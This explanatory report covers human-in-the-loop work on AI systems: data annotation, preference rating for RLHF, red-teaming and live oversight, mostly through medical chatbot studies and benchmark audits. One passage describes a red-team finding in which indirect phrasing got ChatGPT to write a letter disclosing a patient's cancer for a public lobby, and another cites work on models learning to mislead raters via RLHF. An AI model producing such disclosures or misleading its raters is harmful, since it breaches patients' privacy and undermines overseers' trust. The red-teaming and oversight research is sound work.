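# Skills for human-in-the-loop work: data annotation, preference rating, red-teaming and live oversight

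## Four kinds of work called human in the loop

"Human in the loop" describes any arrangement in which a person's input is part of building or running an AI system. It covers at least four kinds of work. In data annotation, an annotator follows written guidelines to attach labels, reference answers or marking criteria to data. In preference rating, a rater judges which of two or more answers from a model is better. In red-teaming, a red-teamer deliberately tries to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the fault. In live oversight, an overseer watches or is responsible for a system while it runs and has the power to intervene.

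The same people sometimes do more than one of these jobs. Whether they can do them all equally well depends on what each job requires, and it matters to anyone who hires, trains or tests them.

### The four jobs in a medical chatbot

A company that builds a chatbot to answer patients' questions could employ people in all four jobs. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text.

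| Job | Input | Output | Time allowed | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | A patient's question and written guidelines | A reference answer, or criteria for marking answers | No patient is waiting; the work can go through several rounds | Developers, to train or test the model |
| Rater | A question and two replies | A choice between the replies | Long enough to read both | Developers, to train the model or rank it against others |
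| Red-teamer | Access to the chatbot and a list of harms to look for | Prompts that draw out dangerous advice, with the replies | A session or a longer campaign, away from real patients | Developers, to repair the model and test later versions |
| Overseer | A live conversation | A decision to leave it alone, correct it or stop it | Seconds to minutes | The patient in the conversation |

Medical questions often have more than one acceptable answer. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test of chatbots that draws on real online consultations in China, therefore marks replies against a rubric, a list of criteria that often has a weight for each item, rather than a single model answer. Physicians review a draft rubric for each case and report what is missing or wrongly weighted, such as a failure to penalise an unsupported diagnosis. Software then revises the rubric, and the rounds continue until the physicians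 have no more corrections. The original doctor's reply is only a starting point. The physicians have to anticipate other good answers, and their feedback removes criteria that follow the original reply too closely.

A rater needs less foresight, because the answers already exist. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a website where clinicians type in their own questions, see replies from two randomly chosen models, and pick one reply, a tie or neither. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 choices. Recording a choice this way takes little effort, but it leaves most of the rater's thinking out of the data. Clinicians could add a reason, but only 153 choices came with one. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The clinicians also tended to pick the longer reply (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), although length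 did not significantly predict the choice after controlling for other features.

The red-teamer looks for replies that could hurt someone. Some of the worst read well but leave out essential information, and only someone who knows what the answer should include will notice. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives two examples. In one, a self-described alcoholic asks how to quit, and the chatbot doesn't mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. In the other, a parent asks about a child's fever, and the chatbot doesn't mention that an infant under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care.

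Red-teaming a medical model takes technical skill as well as medical knowledge. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, with at least one medical and one computing expert at each table. The clinicians contributed realistic and ethically awkward scenarios, and the technical participants contributed ways of phrasing requests to test a model's limits. One method that worked was to ask indirectly. The model said it was not acceptable to leave health information in a public place, but when a participant requested a letter telling a patient of his brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of his workplace, the model wrote it. The group ran 376 prompts through four versions of ChatGPT and judged 20.1% of the 1,504 replies inappropriate. Those versions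 date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentage is out of date, but the division of labour is still instructive.

Live oversight can involve real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes a medical history and suggests possible diagnoses, with 100 patients of a Boston clinic. Seven physicians took turns watching the conversations live through a shared screen. They were trained to stop a chat for any of four reasons: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chatbot, potential clinical harm, or the patient's own request. They didn't stop any chats, but a physician spoke to the patient on three occasions: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation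 was still to come.

Other services give the overseer more time. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes Mo, a chatbot that the French health insurer Alan added to its medical chat service. A doctor has to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, and takes over the conversation after hiding one. The Boston physicians could interrupt at once, but a patient at Alan might read bad advice, and perhaps act on it, minutes before a doctor hides it.

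Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call both arrangements real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or change a single output before it does harm. They distinguish it from slower work on the system as a whole, such as a designer watching for declining accuracy over many cases or a compliance officer enforcing regulations and contracts. In this report, live oversight means the real-time work.

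### How raters' choices train a model

Wu and colleagues use clinicians' choices to rank chatbots. Developers more often want such choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that raters prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic three-step procedure for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

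1. Workers write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 prompts in this case, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This is annotation.
2. Workers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer.
3. The first model answers a further 31,000 or so prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

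In the third step, the reward model replaces the human raters. It learns from pairs of answers that raters have compared. It gives each answer a number, and the gap between the two numbers is converted into a predicted probability. Under a common rule, the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of zero means a rater is equally likely to pick either answer, a gap of one means a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of two means 88%. Training then compares the prediction with the rater's choice. If the reward model gave the chosen answer a low probability, training raises that answer's number and lowers the other's, and the lower the probability, the larger the change. After thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. Wu and colleagues use the same rule for their ranking, but they give a number to each chatbot rather than to each answer.

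The reward model's training data record which answer won but not why. If raters consistently favour a confident tone, the model will learn to score it highly, whereas their random slips tend to cancel out over many pairs. The choice of raters therefore matters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own workers and researchers. The method still worked well enough that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

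### Why one phrase covers all four

These jobs share a name but have little else in common. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the name to three traditions that have since merged. In machine learning, the human supplies data that a model learns from. In aviation, the human operator supervises automatic equipment and has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential action before the machine takes it. Annotators and raters belong to the machine-learning tradition, and overseers to the other two.

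Chang and colleagues note that the term "red-teaming", by contrast, comes from security, where a "red team" plays the attacker against a defending "blue team". A red-teamer is a human in the loop only in the broad sense that the faults they find feed back into building the system.

Wide use has made "human in the loop" vague. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that inconsistent use leaves it unclear what kind of oversight anyone intends. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose classifying the person's role by what would happen if that person did nothing. If the system would produce no output, the person is a "gate", and Baum and Laux would reserve "in the loop" for this case. If the system would carry on, but the person could change or block the result, the person is a "switch", or "on the loop".

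A small change on screen can turn a gate into a switch. A system that acts only after a person approves has a gate. If it instead acts unless the person vetoes within thirty seconds, it has a switch. The difference matters when the person is distracted, because a gate then delays the action while a switch lets the error through. The physicians who watched AMIE served as a switch, since the chat continued unless they spoke up. A doctor who has to sign every prescription that a chatbot drafts serves as a gate. Baum and Laux add that a gate is not automatically a safeguard, because someone who clicks "approve" every time without looking provides no oversight, even though the process requires their approval.

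The scheme deals with systems in operation, so it fits data annotation, preference rating and red-teaming loosely at best. A preference rater's choice, for example, slightly changes the odds of all later replies rather than permitting or blocking a particular reply to a patient.

The same people often do more than one of these jobs. One team of 40 contractors supplied both the written answers and the rankings for InstructGPT. At Alan, a doctor reviews a message by picking one of four rating icons, one of which hides the message from the patient, so the same click serves as both rating and oversight. Some of the AMIE supervisors later graded the chatbot's conversations, although Brodeur and colleagues made sure nobody graded a conversation they had supervised. That precaution suggests they saw some risk in combining the roles. Baum and Laux also warn that a person who both operates and oversees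 a process may lack the distance to judge it.

### How each job is scored

Annotation usually has no answer key, so employers often start by measuring agreement, the share of items to which two workers give the same label. Raw agreement can make the work look better than it is, because some labels match by chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 chatbot replies as harmless or harmful. They agree on 90, and each calls 90 harmless. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would both say "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% by chance.

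Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest amount above chance that was possible: (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is the better measure here because the harmful replies are the ones that matter for a medical chatbot, and the annotators often disagreed about which those were. Each flagged ten replies as harmful, but only five replies were flagged by both.

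Experts' agreement can fall in the same range. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians scored answers to patients' questions. Their agreement on safety was between 0.44 and 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for groups of raters, which was lower than their agreement on the other qualities they scored. The study suggests that clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much cautionary language they expect. A low kappa can therefore mean careless workers, vague guidelines or an honest difference of opinion, and the number alone does not show which. This is a particular problem with raters, because a developer may want to know how their opinions differ. A high kappa does not guarantee correct answers, since two people can make the same mistake. One remedy is the planted test, an item with a known answer or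 fault that an employer slips into normal work.

Measuring an overseer's work takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real faults the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound actions the overseer wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since an overseer who stops every conversation has a perfect hit rate but is useless. A test that counts only hits "rewards suspicion" (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models, gives the example of a 99% hit rate with a 58% false alarm rate, which means the overseer flags almost every error but also more than half of the correct recommendations.

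Suppose instead that 20 of 1,000 medical chats are dangerous, and that a doctor stops 18 of those along with 49 of the 980 sound ones. The hit rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that supplies these terms, combines the two rates into one measure of how well a person tells faults from sound work. It converts each rate to a position on the bell curve, then subtracts the false alarm position from the hit position. The doctor scores about 2.9 and the suspicious overseer about 2.1, even though the overseer has the higher hit rate. But 49 of the doctor's 67 interruptions were needless, because dangerous chats are rare. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a needless interruption.

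Supervisors in the AMIE study stopped no chats. This is reassuring about the chatbot, but without faults to catch, the supervisors' hit rate can't be measured. An employer who wants to measure attention in a system that seldom fails has to plant faults. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing so, partly because they think supervising automation for long periods weakens the ability to supervise it.

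None of these measures suits a red-teamer. A hit rate requires a known total of faults, and nobody knows how many a chatbot has left. Agreement helps confirm annotators' answers, but it is undesirable among red-teamers because the developer pays twice for the same fault. The developer needs faults that are not yet on the list, so the natural score is the number of new faults found. The share of prompts that succeed is a poor substitute because it depends heavily on the prompts and the model. In the study by Chang and colleagues, 12 of the 376 prompts drew a bad reply from every version of ChatGPT, while 81 drew a good reply from the oldest version and a bad one from a newer version.

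Counting new faults also takes judgement, because someone has to decide whether a reply is a fault, whether it differs from earlier ones and how serious it is. Otherwise, ten trivial variations would count for more than one lethal omission. Chang and colleagues had two medically trained reviewers assess each reply, with a third to settle disagreements. This reviewing is annotation, so even a pure red-teaming project needs annotators as well as red-teamers.

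The cases in the following sections all have a public record, in research papers, official investigations or press reports, of who did the work, what the task was and how it turned out. Jobs that researchers chose to study and jobs that went badly wrong are overrepresented as a result, so the cases are a poor guide to how common a practice is or how well a typical worker performs. They are more useful for learning what a job demanded in practice and which measures caught or missed a failure. They don't show whether separate workforces do better than a mixed one, which would take a study in which both did the same tasks. No such study appears to exist, so advice on dividing the jobs has to be inferred from how people performed within each.

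## Data annotation: doctors' marking criteria and experts' exam answers

An annotator's first duty is to apply a written guideline the same way to every item. No guideline covers everything, so the annotator also has to notice and report items it doesn't cover. Inventing a private rule does more harm than making an occasional mistake, because the rule affects every similar item and nobody else knows it exists.

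*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary labelling job in unusual detail. Twelve annotators, from master's students to professors, read research papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They recorded what each paper disclosed about the people who labelled its data. Their form had 26 categories, including pay, training and recruitment, and the annotators usually chose each answer from a fixed list. Definitions, examples and coding rules appeared in the same interface.

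The group refined the categories through pilot rounds and long discussions, but deciding how many annotation jobs a paper contained still took work. Under the guideline, labelling a set of tweets for sentiment and then for stance, with different instructions, counted as two jobs. When two annotators disagreed on the count, a third read the paper, and if that didn't settle it, the group dropped the paper. They also dropped complicated papers that at least two annotators thought contained more than three jobs. This left 41 of the 61 papers. Dropping papers was better than guessing, but the remaining set was probably easier to label than the literature as a whole.

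The annotators, working independently, gave the same value 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, averaged 0.585. It was above 0.8 for facts that papers tend to state outright, such as pay, and lower for things a reader often has to infer, such as the annotators' expertise. Agreement varied this much even though the same people used the same guideline, so it is worth measuring separately for each category.

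Language models can now do some of this work about as well as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of six models that Kunilovskaya and colleagues tried, matched the group's final labels 79.9% of the time and individual annotators' first attempts 74.8% of the time. The human labels cost about €6,300 for 72 jobs, or €88 each. The model then processed 2,667 jobs for €8,300, or about €3 each. Such low prices put pressure on generalist annotators, and companies have already laid some of them off. People are still needed for the guideline itself, the disputed items and the items that require specialist knowledge.

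### What a second and third annotator add

Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no label, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of items (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). The majority is therefore right on 89.6%. With five such annotators, the majority would be right on 94.2%.

An employer can get the same result as a majority vote of three annotators, without paying for three full sets of labels, by having two people label everything and a third label only the items on which they differ. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, the third labels 32% of the items (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a version of this arrangement, but their annotators tried to settle differences by discussion before calling in a third.

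The gain from majority voting depends on annotators making different mistakes, so hiring more people who misread the guideline in the same way won't help. For example, if three annotators all misread an ambiguous sentence, they might get the same 10% of items wrong. If each is still right on 80% of items overall, each must be right on 88.9% of the rest. The majority is then right on 86.9% of all items, compared with 89.6% if their mistakes were independent. If the shared misreading affects 15% of items, the figure falls to 84.2%, and at 20% three annotators do no better than one.

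Agreement on these items also looks perfect, so an employer who re-examines only disputed labels will never find them. A planted test can expose the problem if its author reads the guideline correctly. An annotator who notices the ambiguity can also expose it by reporting it, but one who only votes differently will always be outvoted two to one. Group discussion before the work starts makes people more consistent, but if the group settles on a wrong reading, everyone will apply it consistently.

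### Doctors who write marking criteria

Some annotators write rubrics instead of attaching labels, so they have to anticipate replies they haven't seen. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how chatbots respond in conversations about health and marks their replies against criteria that physicians wrote. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, HealthBench has 5,000 items and a companion test, HealthBench Professional, has 525.

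A language model, rather than a doctor, marks the thousands of replies from each new model. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-4.1 to mark HealthBench and GPT-5.4 to mark HealthBench Professional. Physicians' judgement therefore affects the final score only through the wording of each criterion and the points attached to it.

The points a doctor assigns to each criterion matter as much as its wording. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria for replies to a parent's question about a feverish child. A reply earns 10 points for warning that an infant under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care, 6 for asking the child's age, and 4 for explaining how to keep the child comfortable. A friendly reply that asks the age and gives comfort advice but omits the warning scores 10 out of 20, and so does a blunt reply that gives only the warning. If the doctor thinks the blunt reply is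 much safer, the weights are wrong. Raising the warning to 20 points gives the friendly reply 33% and the blunt one 67%. Choosing the weights takes clinical judgement, and so does checking how they would score replies that nobody has written yet.

The writer also has to make each criterion clear to a marker who knows nothing else about the case. In GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, models answer questions about long professional documents. When Artificial Analysis runs the test, the marking model receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but never the document. A criterion such as "gives the correct threshold" would be useless there because the marker can't look the threshold up, so the criterion has to include the number.

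Criteria that combine several demands cause a different problem. In another of the firm's tests, made up of simulated office projects, the marking model must fail a criterion if any required element is missing, with no partial credit. If a criterion requires both the temperature and the age limit, a reply with only one of them gets no marks for it. That is sometimes right, since half a warning may be no use to a parent, but the writer should combine demands only when all-or-nothing marking is intended.

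Strict scoring also magnifies the effect of errors in the rubric. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, about 13 per task, and its main score counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion for its task. If 1% of the criteria were wrong, and the errors fell at random, about 12% of the tasks would contain at least one error, and a model could fail those tasks by answering correctly. Averaging over all criteria would reduce the effect, because one bad criterion out of 13 would remove only about 8% of a good answer's marks.

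Artificial Analysis adjusts HealthBench scores for the length of the reply, presumably because a long reply has more chances to satisfy some criterion, whether or not a patient would want to read it.

Two doctors might still write different rubrics for the same case, because clinicians differ in how much risk they tolerate. If one doctor writes a rubric alone, that doctor's risk tolerance becomes the marking standard. Review by other physicians, as in the repeated rounds for *MedRealMM*, at least gives them a chance to object.

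### An exam that had to defeat the models

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 exam questions across many academic fields, each with one correct answer. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their article in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), says they created HLE because models had scored over 90% on popular tests such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding, so those tests could no longer show which models were best.

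*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws on questions that subject experts submitted in competition for prizes. A question could go forward only if leading models failed it, and the contributor also had to supply the correct answer and a rationale for it. Contributors were therefore doing something close to red-teaming when they looked for questions that models would fail, and annotation when they supplied the reference answers.

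The job of writing a hard question conflicts with the job of writing a correct key. The models' answers won't match the key if a contributor writes a hard question with a correct key, or an easy question with a wrong one. The screening software can't distinguish these cases, so a contributor who has made an honest mistake sees what looks like success. In the medical red-teaming exercise by Chang and colleagues, by contrast, separate reviewers decided whether a reply was actually faulty.

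HLE's questions were also reviewed in two rounds. In the first, reviewers with relevant knowledge rated how well each question fitted its field and how difficult it was. They were supposed to look for precise questions with a single objective answer. The second round selected the best-reviewed questions, and after release the organisers invited the public to report errors. But reviewers did not have to verify a full rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. Answers to questions that are too hard for leading models often take an expert longer than that to check, so the exemption applied mostly where a check would have been most useful.

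### How the filter collects wrong answers

A small example, with illustrative numbers that don't come from HLE, shows how much damage the filter can do. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. Models miss 10% of the correctly keyed questions and 98% of the wrongly keyed ones, since they match a wrong key only by making the same mistake as the contributor. The organisers then keep only the questions that the models miss.

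| | Correct key | Wrong key | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Kept because models missed them | 95 | 49 | 34% |

The share of unsound questions rose between the two rows because the filter removed 855 sound questions and only one unsound one, not because anyone became less careful. A review that then caught half of the wrong answer keys, without rejecting any sound question, would still leave about a fifth of the exam with wrong answer keys.

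Better models make the problem worse. If they missed only 5% of the correctly keyed questions, the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions would rise to about 51%. If they missed half, it would be about 9%. An organiser who repeats the exercise with stronger models therefore needs more checking per question than last time, even if the contributors are just as good.

### The audits and the organisers' reply

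In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's chemistry and biology answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used both a literature-searching agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the rule that questions had to be ones the models failed to answer correctly. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

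FutureHouse's examples vary in strength. For a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, the key was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a handful of atoms of it, that it may be a solid, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. For a question about what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, the key was nectar. FutureHouse could find no such record, although the contributor had written in the rationale that several papers contained one. Failing to find a paper is weaker evidence against a key than finding one that contradicts it, and a contradicting paper can also be wrong. The 30% is best read as the share of answers that an expert had good reason to challenge.

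Phan and colleagues responded by adding their own checks to their paper. They found expert disagreement of 15.4% across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They argued that such rates are normal for tests at this level. They also pointed out that the result depends on how many experts have to object. If one dissenter is enough to flag a question, the rate for the biology, chemistry and health questions rises to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure.

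The better threshold depends on what the flags are for. Suppose three reviewers independently check each question, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to a correct answer key and a 60% chance of objecting to a wrong one. If one objection is enough to flag a question, they flag 94% of the wrong keys but also 27% of the correct ones. If two are needed, they flag only 65% of the wrong keys and 3% of the correct ones. The low threshold makes sense for deciding which questions to re-examine, and the high one for deciding which to discard without further work. Neither flag rate is an error rate, so an organiser who wants one has to find out who was right about each flagged question.

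Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went further and re-examined all 2,500 questions. The team, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, asked outside experts to judge each question, answer and rationale separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed the results. If a question's fault seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and an in-house expert chose or combined them. Repairs could not change what the question was meant to test.

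Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. The uncertain group partly reflects the reviewers' limits, because it includes questions they could not agree on or lacked the knowledge to decide. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle an answer more reliably.

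The corrections raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the wording or the key, scores rose from between 8% and 20% to between 43% and 52%. This fits the selection effect, because the models had often been losing marks for answers that experts later accepted. However, models' answers helped the reviewers find faults and suggest repairs, so the new keys may favour the answers models tend to give. Alibaba also builds one of the models in the comparison, but that model's gain of about 8 points was typical, and the corrections didn't change the ranking of the seven models in the results.

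The original organisers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reports that they cleaned up the original questions with input from research communities and split the set evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The firm warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores with its older HLE scores, because 272 of the new set's questions include images and the older scores used only text questions. Artificial Analysis has also had to correct ambiguous and mistaken questions in its own test of factual knowledge. Organisers of such tests have to budget for annotation that continues after release.

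### What field knowledge adds

Someone without pharmacy training would probably have accepted another of the HLE answers that FutureHouse challenged. The question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, based on the US Pharmacopeia, the official American standard for medicines. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the standard to mean that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. Spotting this requires knowing enough to ask whether vials and ampoules fall under the same rule, and then checking the standard.

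The person who wrote the key presumably had relevant knowledge too, but no second person had the time to check it. Five minutes might be enough to see that an answer is plausible, but an expert's wrong answer will usually be plausible too. Zhai and colleagues found much the same pattern across biology and medicine. Among the questions in that field that did not pass unchanged, more than 92% had sound wording, but about 38% had an invalid answer.

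Experts' practical knowledge sometimes leads them to answer a different question from the one they wrote. One HLE item was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small model draft the next words for the large one to accept or reject. The question was how often the large model would accept the drafts if the two models were identical. In theory it always would, because both models give each word the same probability. The contributor's answer was a rate below 100%, because graphics chips can round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. That is true of real hardware, but the reviewers judged that the question was about the algorithm. The contributor needed to change the answer or word the question more clearly.

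Clear writing matters more in some fields than in others. In computer science, 95% of the faults that Zhai and colleagues corrected in question wording were errors of notation, formatting or terminology. One chemistry question had a more basic fault. Its author had used the wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy the equation. Another chemist could have found the error by redoing the calculation, and a non-specialist who was good at checking might have found it too, given the right constants. Finding the errors in the ampoule and snakefly questions required someone who knew the literature or how to search it.

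An employer hiring annotators for difficult material therefore needs to know more than their qualifications. Published papers often omit some of this information. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used their model to survey 2,667 annotation jobs in 1,603 NLP papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers mentioned the annotators' expertise in 86.5% of jobs and how the researchers had recruited them in 90.4%. They mentioned training in only 18.7% and language proficiency in 24.0%, and released the guidelines in 34.1%.

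The figure for expertise should be read cautiously because a broad description of the annotators can count as reporting it, and this was one of the categories on which the human annotators agreed less well. The survey also selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned annotation, which may make reporting look better than it is across the field. Some researchers may also have trained their annotators without reporting it. Still, papers that used people to evaluate models reported less about recruitment, training and quality control than papers that used them to create data. Readers who want to copy a successful evaluation will seldom learn how the researchers prepared the people they hired, though they will often learn who those people were.

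## Preference rating: crowdworkers and experts judging the same answers

A rater often has to choose between two answers when neither is simply correct, whereas an annotator's label is usually right or wrong, even if it takes an expert to tell. One reply to a worried parent might be accurate but hard to follow, and the other clear but vague about when to call a doctor. The rater has to decide how much each fault matters, and must not favour an answer merely because it is long or sounds confident. People often fail at this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy.

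Careful people with the same instructions still disagree. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in RLHF, researchers gave workers at Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The researchers agreed with the workers' choices only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries, compared with 25% for random guessing. Many of the answers came from the same model and were similar, so they often differed little in quality.

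*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,000 pairs of answers, each scored by three to five people. In 24% of the pairs, raters favoured opposite answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

### How OpenAI screened its raters

OpenAI found its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Ouyang and colleagues describe a four-part screening process.

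| Part | What OpenAI looked at | Approximate pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Agreement with the researchers on which texts could provoke strong negative feelings | 75% |
| Ranking answers | Agreement with the researchers on overall quality | 75% |
| Writing answers to sensitive prompts | The researchers' score for each answer, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Self-assessment | The topics and cultural groups for which candidates felt able to recognise sensitive speech | None |

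The pass marks were flexible, and the final choice was partly subjective. OpenAI used the self-assessment to build a team that could recognise offence to many groups, because it could not legally hire by demographic group. Two of the other parts rewarded candidates for judging as the researchers did, and the third tested writing, an annotator's skill. None of them directly tested whether a candidate could catch a factual error.

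The selected contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without a screening test and which produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. High agreement is therefore no proof of careful selection. The screening may still have worked, since OpenAI was not selecting people for agreement with each other, and a team chosen for its sensitivity to many groups might well disagree more.

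The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the selected contractors did. In another test, OpenAI divided its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. Swapping one contractor for another therefore made little difference, but all of them came from the same two suppliers, so the result can't be extended to experts.

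Ratings also depended on the instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases for the final evaluation. In the evaluation, they could still prefer a less truthful or less harmless answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly worse in the other respects, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. The same rater could therefore choose opposite answers in the two phases while following the instructions correctly.

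OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because that required too much guessing about how someone might use the answer. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

### The same answers, two groups of raters

The 2024 dataset MultiPref allows a direct comparison between crowdworkers and experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair of answers in MultiPref received four ratings, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The 227 raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately.

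Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalysed all 10,461 comparisons in MultiPref. The two experts who rated a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. Raters could choose either answer or call a tie. About 26% of all MultiPref ratings are ties, and among the rest, the second answer won 1.78 times as often as the first. Two people who chose at random in those proportions would agree about 36% of the time. If the experts' ratings had the same mix, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.2. They would then have agreed more often than chance, but not nearly often enough to suggest a shared standard.

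Each group had only two raters, so a disagreement left no majority. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these, including cases where one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, where the creators of a chatbot test and outside experts had rated the same answers, the figure was similar, at 8.5%.

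The 9.2% amounts to about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the whole dataset. In most of the other comparisons, at least one group was split, so the overall rate of disagreement depends on how an analyst breaks ties. Under one rule Jha tried, which breaks ties in favour of the first answer, the groups chose opposite winners 29.8% of the time.

These figures don't prove that experts and crowdworkers judge differently. Suppose that in every comparison, 80% of raters would prefer one answer and 20% the other, whatever their qualifications. Two raters would both pick the popular answer 64% of the time and the unpopular one 4% of the time. If two such pairs rated the same answers and each pair agreed internally, the pairs would choose opposite winners 11% of the time. Jha could test whether the groups differ by putting one expert and one crowdworker in each pair and checking whether these mixed pairs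 contradict each other less often, but the paper reports no such test. The 9.2% is better read as the risk that a new pair of raters would reverse a result on which the first pair agreed.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref twice, once from the experts' ratings and once from the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times. A model's score is its average result over many comparisons, so a reversal that turns a win into a loss can be offset by one in the model's favour. The models' win rates under crowdworkers ranged from 2.1 percentage points lower to 2.8 points higher than under experts. Most neighbouring models were at least 2.5 points apart, and one gap was 11.1 points, so these shifts were not enough to change the order.

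A longer ranking would probably be less stable because the models' scores would be closer together. If ten models covered the same range, neighbours would be about 2.2 points apart. Each neighbouring pair would then have about a 20% chance of swapping places, based on Jha's estimate of how much the choice of raters moves scores. With nine such pairs, the chance that none swaps is only 14% (roughly 0.8 to the ninth power, calculated from unrounded figures). With 20 models, at least one swap would be almost certain.

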